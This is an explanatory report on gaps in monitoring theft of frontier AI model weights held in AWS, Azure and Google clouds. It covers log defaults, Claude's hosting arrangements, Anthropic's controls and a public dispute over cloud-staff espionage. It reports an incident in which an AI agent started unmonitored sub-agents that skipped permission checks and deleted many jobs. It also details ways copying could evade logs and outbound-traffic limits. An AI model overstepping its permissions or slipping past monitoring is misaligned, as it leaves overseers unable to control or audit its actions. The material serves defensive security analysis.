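# Monitoring Gaps Between Cloud Providers and AI Developers That Host Frontier Model Weights

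## Who watches which layer when AI weights sit in a rented cloud

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable of their time) and own the weights, often keep them on machines that belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so both companies guard the same files. The provider monitors its buildings, hardware, core software and staff. The developer monitors the programs it runs and the accounts it has opened. A monitoring gap is a place where someone could copy the weights without leaving either company a usable record that it recognises as evidence of theft.

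### Where copies of the weights exist

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of the whole training effort. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Weights are also compact, unlike research techniques, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as scattered across code, documents and people's heads and impossible to isolate as a single digital artifact.

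A model's size on disk is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A trillion weights fill two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte at one byte each, a common way to save memory when running a model. In 2024 RAND, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. It reasoned that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The argument is strongest for copies leaving the data centre. Two terabytes take nearly four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit connection, but less than three minutes to cross a 100-gigabit link of the kind that connects machines inside a data centre, where transfers of that size are routine.

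While a developer serves a model to users, the model's weights exist in several places at once. The master copy is a set of files in a storage service or on a disk. To serve the model, a machine fetches those files over the provider's network into its main memory, then moves the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors) that do the model's arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the server splits it across several. The weights stay there for as long as the machine serves the model. A busy model runs on many such groups of accelerators, each holding a full set of weights, so there can be far more copies in memory than in storage.

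Encryption protects these places unevenly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has encrypted every new file that customers upload to S3, its main storage service, since January 2023, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. This protects the files if someone steals a disk drive, but anyone using an account with permission to read a file still receives it decrypted. A developer can also require permission to use the encryption key, but the machine that serves the model must have both permissions. That machine must also hold the weights in readable form, because an accelerator cannot do arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed.

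Every Google Cloud customer inherits its default encryption, but encrypting data in use requires a separate product, Confidential Computing. In products of this type, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's underlying software cannot read. This limits what someone working from the provider's layers could copy, but a thief who has taken over the developer's own program on the machine can still read the weights.

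### The layers, from the building to the model server

Cloud providers divide security work under what they call the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs there. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS operates everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the buildings, while the customer manages the guest operating system, the applications and the firewall settings. Each company can usually observe events in the layers it runs, but it learns about the other's layers only from records the other passes on.

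The building and hardware belong to the provider, and only the provider has the door records, camera footage, and records of server repairs and disk disposal. AWS lists physical controls among those a customer fully inherits, and it gives customers compliance documents for evaluating them. At this level, a developer therefore relies on documents about the provider's controls and cannot see the events themselves.

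The hypervisor is software that runs on the hardware and divides one physical machine among several customers' virtual machines. It allots memory to each virtual machine and, unless confidential computing is in force, can also read that memory, including any model weights in use. Such a read leaves no trace inside the virtual machine for the developer's security tools to find, so only the provider could have a record of it.

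AWS runs all the infrastructure of its S3 storage service, including the operating system, while the developer decides which accounts may read which files and how to encrypt them. Because every request passes through AWS's software, AWS can record every read. The developer depends on the logs AWS makes available.

The provider builds and runs the identity system, which checks whether the account behind a request has permission, and the customer writes the rules. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists accounts and access management, along with data and endpoints, as the customer's responsibility under every type of service. A developer can monitor sign-ins and permission changes but cannot inspect the checks themselves, so if the system wrongly accepts a request, the developer may see an ordinary approved request or nothing at all.

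On a rented virtual machine, the developer runs the guest operating system and, on top of it, the model server, the program that loads the weights and answers users' requests. The developer can monitor these layers more closely than the provider can, recording each login, running program and outgoing connection. From outside, the provider can measure how busy the machine is and how much traffic leaves it, but cannot readily tell whether that traffic contains answers to users or weights.

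The split of security work between cloud provider and customer depends on what the customer rents. Google Cloud assigns most of the work to the customer for rented machines. The two share more of it for platforms, where the provider supplies the environment that runs the customer's code, and the provider does most of it for finished software. In all three cases, the provider is responsible for the network and infrastructure, and the customer for its data and access policies.

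As a cloud customer hands more duties to the provider, it can see less of the system. Dhooghe, Park and colleagues point out in *Measuring Attack Observability in Cloud Telemetry Logs* that a customer can collect system logs inside a rented virtual machine but often can't in a managed service, where it has no access to the operating system or the software above it. The provider's logs are then the only source of evidence.

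For AI models, this shift can move responsibility for the weights themselves from the customer to the provider. A Microsoft guide makes customers responsible for securing models they build on rented infrastructure. For managed AI services, Microsoft takes responsibility for the infrastructure and for hosting the model. In its more detailed chart for AI, Microsoft places weights in an "AI platform" layer and says that security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task. All these charts divide the work between a provider and a customer, and the customer of a managed AI service is typically a business that sends prompts to somebody else's model. When a developer lets a provider offer its model this way, as Anthropic does with Claude, there is a third party, the developer that owns the weights, and the charts have no column for it.

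The division of responsibility is also least clear during an incident, when it matters most. Google Cloud concedes that customer and provider responsibilities in incident management "aren't easily defined", and that many incidents require the provider's help to investigate.

### Three kinds of log and their default settings

A control-plane log records changes to cloud resources, such as creating a disk, deleting a storage bucket (a container for files) or granting a permission. The three large providers, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, switch this log on for every customer. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a searchable record that nobody can alter. Each search covers one account in one geographical region, so a developer with many accounts must search them one by one or set up a wider collection of its own. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that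 Azure's equivalent, the activity log, does not typically capture reads, and that it is the only place that stores the name of whoever created a resource. Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* splits these records into Admin Activity logs, for changes that users make, and System Event logs, for changes that Google's own systems make. Customers can't turn off either log, so they get a record of some of the provider's automatic actions.

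A data-access log records reads and writes of the stored data itself. It is the most direct evidence of a theft of weights from storage, but on all three clouds it is off until the customer turns it on.

AWS calls these entries "data events". They include requests for files in S3 and reads of blocks from a disk snapshot, a saved copy of a disk's contents. AWS does not log data events by default and charges extra for logging them, according to its *Logging data events*. With default settings, a developer would have a record that someone had made a snapshot of a disk holding weights, but not that someone had read the snapshot's blocks through that interface.

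Azure generates log entries but doesn't store them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies which categories to keep and where to send them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. For stored files, Microsoft offers separate categories for reads, writes and deletions, so a customer could record deletions without recording reads. Google's Data Access audit logs are off by default for every service except parts of BigQuery, its data-analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Google Cloud says this is because of the volume of entries.

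Retention varies too. Google Cloud lets a customer keep data-access log entries in a project for between one day and ten years, but the default period is short.

| Provider | Control-plane log | Default retention | Log of reads of stored files | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | On | 90 days | Off | None; the customer sets up the store |
| Microsoft (Azure) | On | 90 days | Not collected | None; the customer chooses a destination |
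| Google Cloud | On | 400 days | Off, except parts of BigQuery | 30 days once on |

A developer with frontier weights to protect has good reason to change these starting points, and the providers' manuals do not show what any particular developer has done.

Even with data-access logs on, some entries are missing or incomplete. Google Cloud writes no audit entries for access to resources that are open to everyone. If an administrator accidentally made a bucket of weights public, the control-plane log would record the permission change, but no audit log would record the downloads. When one AWS account reads a file in another account's bucket, AWS sends the record to both accounts if both have configured their logs. But if the visiting account uses an email address to give someone access to a file, the bucket owner's copy omits the address and the grant, and shows only that the visiting account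 changed an access list.

Using an encryption key can leave a partial trace even when file logs are off. Dhooghe and colleagues reproduce an AWS log entry that shows the key service generating a data key. AWS labels this a management event, a type it records by default, and customers cannot exclude key-service events from the default history. A developer that encrypts its weights with a key held in that service should therefore get some record of the key's use without turning on extra logging, though this is weaker evidence than a record of access to the file.

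The remaining kind, the provider-internal log, records activity by the provider's own systems and staff, including hypervisor faults, repairs and engineers' commands. Customers normally cannot see it or configure what it records. Some providers release extracts, such as Google's Access Transparency logs of staff access to customer content.

Missing logs have hampered investigations. The US National Security Agency's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024) warns that providers may not enable critical logs by default, which leaves investigators short of information. It cites the SolarWinds intrusions, in which Russian operators took data from their targets' clouds through programming interfaces and conventional web console logs did not record the activity. Those intrusions involved other kinds of data, but model weights stored in a cloud are accessed through the same sort of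 interface.

The best measurement of which attacks customers can see in their logs comes from Dhooghe and colleagues, who carried out 35 attacks on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Several involved duplicating stored files or copying them out automatically. They ran each scenario ten times with the attack and ten times without it, under default and extended logging. Default logs reflected 45 to 48 per cent of the attacks. Extended logs reflected 65 to 88 per cent, depending on the platform, and cost little to enable.

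Two features of the study's design limit how far these figures apply to weights. The study counted an attack as visible if it changed the logs, even if it set off no alarm. Dhooghe and colleagues also assumed the attacker had no access to the provider's systems, and left out attacks on the platform itself. Their results therefore cover only what a customer can see in its own tenant, its separate space in the shared cloud. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the hypervisor and the layers below it.

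### Four kinds of monitoring gap

Copying can escape notice in four ways, and each has a different remedy.

The simplest gap occurs when no system records the access. If someone with a valid account downloads the weights from an S3 bucket whose owner never turned on data events, the developer has no log entry to search, and neither does anyone else unless AWS keeps its own request log. The developer can close this gap for stored files by changing a setting, but only the provider can close it for memory reads from the hypervisor.

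An expired record is a log entry that was written but deleted before anyone looked at it. If weights leave a Google storage bucket in January and the developer grows suspicious in March, the data-access entries will already be gone under the default retention period of 30 days. An incident can take up to 18 months to discover, according to guidance from the NSA and Australia's cyber security agency, as summarised by the security company Blumira. None of the default periods in the table is that long. A developer can buy longer storage, but only for logs that it controls.

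An unshared record is one that one company holds and the other never receives. For example, when one Google service calls another over Google's internal network, Google Cloud replaces the caller's address in the customer's log with the word "private", even if a user triggered the call. Google runs the network, so it could hold the full address that the developer lacks. Companies can arrange to share such records through contracts and product design. Sharing becomes urgent when the company with the record has no reason to be suspicious. A provider might have good evidence that someone read a stretch of memory, but not know that the memory contained weights.

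That provider would have an unrecognised record, an entry that someone can see without being able to tell that it matters. The same thing can happen to a developer. In a managed service, a model server may load the weights through a service identity, an account that the provider creates so that one of its services can act on a customer's resources. The server reads the complete weights every time it starts. If a thief copies the files through the same identity, the log gains another entry of the usual type. To tell theft from routine, an investigator needs to know whether a server started at that hour, and that information has to come from outside the log. The developer has it when the server runs on a rented machine, but in a managed service the provider has it and the developer reading the log may not.

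## Claude on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds

Anthropic develops and owns Claude, a family of AI models that it sells directly and through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Which company could notice a theft of the weights depends on who owns the machines and who operates the inference service (the software that loads the weights and answers customers' prompts), not on who bills the customer. Amazon sells Claude in two forms but operates the service for only one. Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's cloud, and Google operates it on Google's cloud.

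### Two Claude services on AWS

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's managed service for AI models from many developers. AWS sets up a separate "model deployment account" for each developer that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic also states in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its personnel have no access to the infrastructure that runs the models.

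Anthropic's weights therefore sit in an account that Anthropic cannot access, so it cannot turn on data-access logging there, search the control-plane log or check which identities have permission to read the files. Developers cannot see Bedrock's service logs either, according to AWS's *Security*, a guidance page for companies building AI applications.

Amazon Bedrock customers get logs of their own requests to the model, and Anthropic advises them to keep at least 30 days' worth. Reading the weight files would leave no entry in these logs, so only AWS could have a record of it.

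AWS has limited what its own staff can do in the newer part of Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published in December 2025, describes an inference engine whose machines have no login tools for AWS's operators. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also use attestation, in which a security chip signs a measurement of a machine's software so that AWS can check that nobody has altered the software. AWS presents these measures as protection for customers' prompts, but they also remove some ways of copying weights from a running server. They offer less protection against theft from storage, because attestation identifies the running program but does not record who else has read the files it loads. In AWS's later *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, credited Mantle with "protection for model weights" but did not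 explain what that protection is.

Mantle's protections may not extend to Anthropic's latest models. AWS describes attestation for Mantle, but Bedrock serves Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only through a different endpoint. AWS also promises to log and audit staff access to systems that store or process "customer data or metadata", but it does not specify whether that includes the weights of a supplier, which is Anthropic's role on Bedrock. The promise would cover a server that holds both weights and prompts, but it might not cover a storage account that holds only weights.

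Seven AWS regions, from Oregon to Stockholm and Melbourne, can answer a Claude request without sending it to another region, so each must hold the weights of at least one Claude model. Any search for suspicious reads of the weights would have to cover all of these regions.

In May 2026, Anthropic and AWS launched a second, similarly named service that Anthropic operates (InfoQ, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure that it manages, while AWS handles billing and checks customers' identities and permissions. Anthropic warns that requests may go to its "primary cloud", which it does not name, and that data may not reside in AWS. Customers use AWS credentials and pay through AWS for both services, but only Bedrock loads the weights on machines that AWS manages.

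### Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform

Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where customers choose and manage AI models. Claude became generally available there in June 2026 with two hosting options, and Anthropic operates both, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic's service runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", it runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Azure provides the endpoint and the billing. Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the operator of the Azure-hosted service.

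Anthropic is therefore more like an ordinary tenant on Azure than on Bedrock. Its software has to load the weights, so Anthropic probably controls the storage that holds them, although neither company has published that detail. If it does, Anthropic itself has to turn on Azure's log of file reads.

The choice of hosting also determines which weights are on Azure. Anthropic offers some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models there, but runs its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, only under the "Hosted on Anthropic" option. That option replaced an earlier preview, which was the only way to use Claude in Foundry before June. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, listed Azure among Claude's outlets in February, but this referred to where customers bought Claude, not where Anthropic ran it.

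Anthropic and Microsoft can compare their records of customers' requests. Each response includes one identifier for Anthropic's systems and another for Azure's, and Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they report a problem. Neither company has described a similar way to compare records of weight files being read.

Google sells Claude through its Agent Platform, called Vertex AI until 2026. The evidence that Google operates the service is good, though less direct than for Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* refers to "partner-operated platforms" and says Google Cloud's terms govern data handling. In *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, Larbi and Nardini (2026), both Google employees, write that the platform provides the computing power, adds machines as demand grows and redirects traffic when a region fails. For example, if a data centre in the central United States is short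 of capacity, a request can go to one in western Europe, so that data centre must also have a copy of the weights.

Google's public documents don't say, as AWS's do, that developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, so Anthropic may or may not have some access to its deployments on Google Cloud. Customers can log their own prompts and answers, and Anthropic notes that turning this on gives neither Google nor Anthropic access to the content. As on Bedrock, those logs record use of the model and would not show someone copying it.

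### Anthropic's direct service

Customers who buy Claude directly from Anthropic use a service that Anthropic runs on rented machines. Anthropic therefore has the same duties as any company that rents infrastructure, and it controls the storage permissions and log settings.

Anthropic can therefore see far more than it can on Bedrock. It can log every read of the weight files and check each one against its servers' start times. Anthropic lists central security monitoring and restrictions on cloud storage among its controls but does not say whether it logs every file read. It would still depend on the provider to detect and report copying through the hypervisor.

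### Claude Gov in classified clouds

Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a variant for US national security work that refuses fewer requests. According to the Risk Report, it ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds in February 2026, when its most capable version was derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks. Anthropic added, "we do not currently monitor usage".

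Two months later, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, so Anthropic had an interest in showing it could not interfere. But its statement about visibility fits what it had written in the Risk Report.

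Monitoring usage is different from monitoring access to weights. To monitor usage, a company examines prompts and answers for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. To monitor access to weights, it records who reads the files, copies the disks or inspects the memory that holds the weights. A thief can copy the files without sending the model a prompt, then run the copy on other machines, where the original operator's usage logs would not record its use. The Risk Report's remark about Claude Gov therefore leaves open whether anyone was watching the weight files. AWS or the government may well have watched them closely, since these clouds are among the most restricted.

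Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The courts then split over whether to suspend the Pentagon's designation. When a customer stops using a model in a classified cloud, someone has to delete the weights and confirm that no copy remains in a backup. A developer without visibility into that cloud has to rely on the operator's assurance that this was done.

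### OpenAI's models and Gemini

Microsoft operates the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* points out, whereas Anthropic operates it for Claude. Two models in the same Foundry catalogue can therefore have different companies running the software that loads their weights.

OpenAI's models are no longer available only on Azure. By November 2026, AWS was also offering OpenAI's proprietary models, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS doesn't let any model developer on Bedrock enter the deployment accounts, so OpenAI should have no more access to its weights there than Anthropic has. At least two cloud providers now run services that load OpenAI's private weights, and a theft from one would not appear in the other's logs.

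Gemini involves only one company. Google trains the models, owns their weights and sells access to them on its own cloud. If a Google engineer saw an unexplained read of a server's memory, a colleague could find out which model was in that memory without consulting another company. A theft could still go unnoticed if records were missing, expired or unrecognised, and Google's cloud and AI teams would still have to talk to each other.

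### Who would hold the log

Public documents mostly establish who runs each service, but they do not cover what happens when someone reads the weight files from storage. The table's answers about logs and alerts are therefore inferred from who appears to control the storage, and its last column lists what the companies have not disclosed.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who would hold the log | Who would hear of it | What public documents leave unsaid |
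|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | Whether AWS must tell Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Probably Anthropic, if it logs reads | Probably Anthropic | Whose storage account holds the files |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google | Google | Whether Anthropic has any access or receives alerts |
| Claude on infrastructure that Anthropic manages (direct service, Claude Platform on AWS, "Hosted on Anthropic") | Anthropic | Anthropic, if it logs reads | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic logs every read |
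| Claude Gov in AWS's classified clouds | Not stated | AWS or the government | AWS or the government | Who controls the storage, and whether Anthropic would hear |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Whether Microsoft must tell OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | Whether AWS must tell OpenAI |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google | How Google's cloud and AI teams share alerts |

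AWS knows when its own servers start, so it is better placed than Anthropic to recognise a theft from Bedrock. Anthropic has more to lose from such a theft, but no public document gives it a right to be told.

Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, argued in the 2025 post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's model weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards for its more capable models, to cloud environments without exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. He did not say who receives the logs, which private contracts may well settle.

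### Customer privacy and the developer's view

AWS keeps developers out of Bedrock's deployment accounts to protect its customers' privacy. A hospital or bank that sends confidential records to Claude may not want Anthropic to read them. AWS assures these customers that Anthropic cannot, because inference happens only inside an account that the developer cannot enter. AWS does not present the closed accounts as a defence against the theft of weights. As a side effect, they also prevent Anthropic from seeing who reads its files there.

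When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the data kept for 30 days to help it catch new attacks and attempts to get around its safeguards. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this broke the promise that had led regulated companies to choose Bedrock. It also found that AWS said the data would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said the retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment.

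AWS has since taken over the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, but it does not share them with Anthropic. Anthropic still requires human review for access to these models. Some large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. Because Anthropic does not see the data, it depends on AWS to check it well for misuse.

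Anthropic operates the Claude service on Azure, so it can see what an operator sees, but some customers object to the arrangement. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Claude through Foundry because the service cannot guarantee processing within the European Union. An engineer quoted in the same article expected German companies to dislike having Anthropic as the operator, and thought OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved. Such concerns favour services run by the cloud provider, where the developer can see least of what happens to its weights.

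AWS could send Anthropic a log of reads of the weight files without revealing anything a Bedrock customer had written. The log would list the identity that made each request, the time and the name of the file, but no prompts or answers. It might show how many servers AWS runs for Claude and when they start, which AWS could have commercial reasons to keep private.

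## What Anthropic's own weight security covers

Anthropic has published a list of ten controls that protect its model weights. Nearly all govern its own employees, accounts and networks. Only one could detect someone copying weights from the underlying host machine, and only if the cloud company passed on a record. Anthropic also names the attackers its programme aims to stop, but its staff and a prominent critic have disagreed since November 2025 about whether these include a cloud provider's employees.

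### Ten controls and where they work

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic sorted the attacks it plans for into six groups: compromised employee devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining unauthorized permissions) and the removal of data. The report lists ten "notable" controls, so Anthropic may have others.

| Control | Layer | Could it notice a copy made beneath Anthropic's accounts? |
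|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | Anthropic's network | Only if the copy leaves through that network |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Identity and permissions | No |
| Only approved software on employee devices | Employee devices | No |
| Hardware keys for signing in | Identity and permissions | No |
| Only approved devices can sign in to systems holding weights | Employee devices, identity | No |
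| Blocks on writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter | Storage, through the provider's policy tools | No, if the copy bypasses those tools |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Identity and permissions | No |
| Separation of more and less sensitive networks | Anthropic's network | No |
| Central log collection with automated anomaly detection | Every layer that sends it logs | Only if the provider sends a record |
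| Rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations | Identity and permissions | No |

The controls are strongest against a thief who works through Anthropic's own accounts. If someone tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake login page, the password is useless without the employee's hardware key, and the login fails from any device that Anthropic has not approved. A stolen privileged session lasts an hour at most, and sensitive operations fail from outside approved network locations. Access to the weights still requires a second employee's approval. Even with access, the thief could not write the files to an outside storage account, and sending them over the network would be slow.

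A cloud provider's engineer, or an intruder in the provider's systems, would not need to sign in to Anthropic, ask it for approval or use an Anthropic laptop to read a host's memory. Unless confidential computing is in use, the weights are on the machine in readable form.

Central monitoring is the exception because it can use any log Anthropic receives. Anthropic describes it as finding suspicious patterns across "our infrastructure" and does not mention logs from the cloud providers' own systems. If a provider did send a record of an engineer's session on a host, Anthropic could check its own list of machines to see whether that host held weights at the time. The provider might be unable to check this itself.

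Anthropic (2026) still displays non-binding security plans from October 2024 on its policy updates page, and these go further on detection than the February list. They include automated alerts on access to weights and decoy files that look like weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so a single read is suspicious, whereas a read of the real weights may be a routine server start. But a decoy only works where Anthropic receives a log of the read. The February list does not mention decoys, and Anthropic may have dropped the idea or may prefer not to advertise it.

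None of the ten controls protects a data centre building, although physical attacks are one of Anthropic's six groups. The 2024 plans cover physical security, including searches for intruders and surveillance devices, but they appear to apply to Anthropic's own premises.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. The time in seconds needed to send them is their size in bytes times eight (to convert to bits), divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

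A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. A limit at the lower speed gives security staff most of a day to notice and stop a transfer that could otherwise finish before anyone had read the alert.

A developer can set a low limit on outbound data from a machine that only answers users, because text takes up little space. A token, the piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, averages about four characters in English, so one terabyte is roughly 250 billion tokens. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would need more than nine months to send that much plain text. Formatting and encryption add to the traffic, but a sudden terabyte would still stand out, except on the internal links that carry weights to new servers.

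A thief can partly work around the limit. Ten machines that can each send 100 megabits a second could together send the weights in a little over two hours, so the developer also has to limit their combined traffic. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the time, with some loss of quality. A thief could also stay far below the limit by sending only three megabits a second. The copy would then take 31 days, and a log that keeps entries for 30 days would have deleted the first records of the transfer by the time it finished.

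The developer's limits on outbound traffic work only if the weights leave through its own network. Data sent by a program on a rented virtual machine passes through a virtual network card to the hypervisor, and from there to the provider's physical network. The developer sets its limits inside the virtual machine or in the rules for its virtual network. Someone who reads the machine's memory from the hypervisor already has the data on the provider's side of the virtual card, so the copy doesn't show up in the developer's traffic measurements.

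The same is true if the provider's software duplicates a disk inside the storage system. The copy would have to cross the provider's outer network to leave the building electronically, and the provider could measure it there. But a terabyte is a small part of that network's traffic, and the provider may not know that it contains weights. Someone who carried a drive out of the building would avoid the network.

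On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the service, any limit is one that AWS sets, whether or not Anthropic asked for it.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report added

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls, according to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern cloud hosts. In February it had marked a redaction on only one control, the second employee's approval.

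The appendix also explains why protecting weights is getting harder. Anthropic is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. It expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. It also expects theft to become more attractive as the company makes it harder to obtain a model's abilities in other ways, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers.

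Uneven security across providers matters because a thief needs only one complete copy. If, for illustration, three hosts each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3 per cent. Adding a fourth host with a 5 per cent chance would raise the total to nearly 8 per cent, even with the first three as secure as before. Anthropic's own controls cannot make up for a weak host if the copying happens at a layer below them.

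The report also disclosed failures in Anthropic's monitoring of its own systems. In each of the two cases below, a record that could have helped investigators did not exist, though neither case involved a known theft of weights.

In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with "very sensitive resources". Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that copied files instead would have left the originals in place and given no such warning. Anthropic's automated review of AI activity still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic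 Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

The other failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A single setting switched off the filters against biological weapons for traffic from outside contractors who were rating Claude's answers, and it also switched off the log of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse when it later searched the transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them separately. An unlogged read of a weight file may leave no other record to search.

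### Habryka's argument about cloud staff

Oliver Habryka's November 2025 post concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. His argument had six premises:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
2. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
3. That promise covered espionage by the cloud providers themselves, because their staff are not "insiders".
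4. Claude's weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
5. With a senior executive's backing, a provider's team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
6. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He did not think its conduct was especially reckless, and wrote that he mainly wanted the policy to mean something.

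The premise about espionage came directly from version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025. It named corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope, along with hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists and Anthropic's own employees. It excluded "sophisticated insiders" and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a provider would not need such an attack against machines in its own buildings. He also thought any list long enough to include Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to about ten groups.

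He inferred where the weights were from the regions where customers could use Claude. That inference holds for Amazon and Google. Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic was announced the day he posted, and the inference was weaker in its case because Claude in Foundry ran on Anthropic-managed infrastructure until June 2026.

The technical dispute is over whether physical access to the hardware is enough to steal a model's weights. Habryka pointed to a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to protect a model from people with such access. He took it as a sign that most data centres did not yet have those protections. A commenter replied that AWS designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating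 such designs. Hardware attestation could give a developer some evidence about a particular host, but it would not rule out every physical attack.

Habryka considered an attempt unlikely. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on Twitter that no company would treat the theft as an ordinary business calculation, because it would be a felony that could send executives to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud with less to gain.

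He also described a scenario in which the theft might pay. In it, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. The expected gain is 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the theft pays only if exposure would cost Microsoft less than 30 per cent of its value. With a 50 per cent chance, that threshold falls to 6 per cent. On these assumptions, better monitoring would deter a provider even if it could not physically prevent copying.

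### The replies from Clinton and Karnofsky

After Jason Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic made no exceptions for cloud environments, Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. That answer concerns what the policy covers and leaves open whether a provider could extract the weights.

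Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said at first that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. His main concern at that level of AI capability was individual terrorists or small groups, and he thought that threat required security that stopped most opportunistic thieves. He added that "insider" could naturally include people outside a company who had authorised access to its systems, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

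The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in this category. He and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100, all working for Anthropic. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic staff to outnumber the outsiders.

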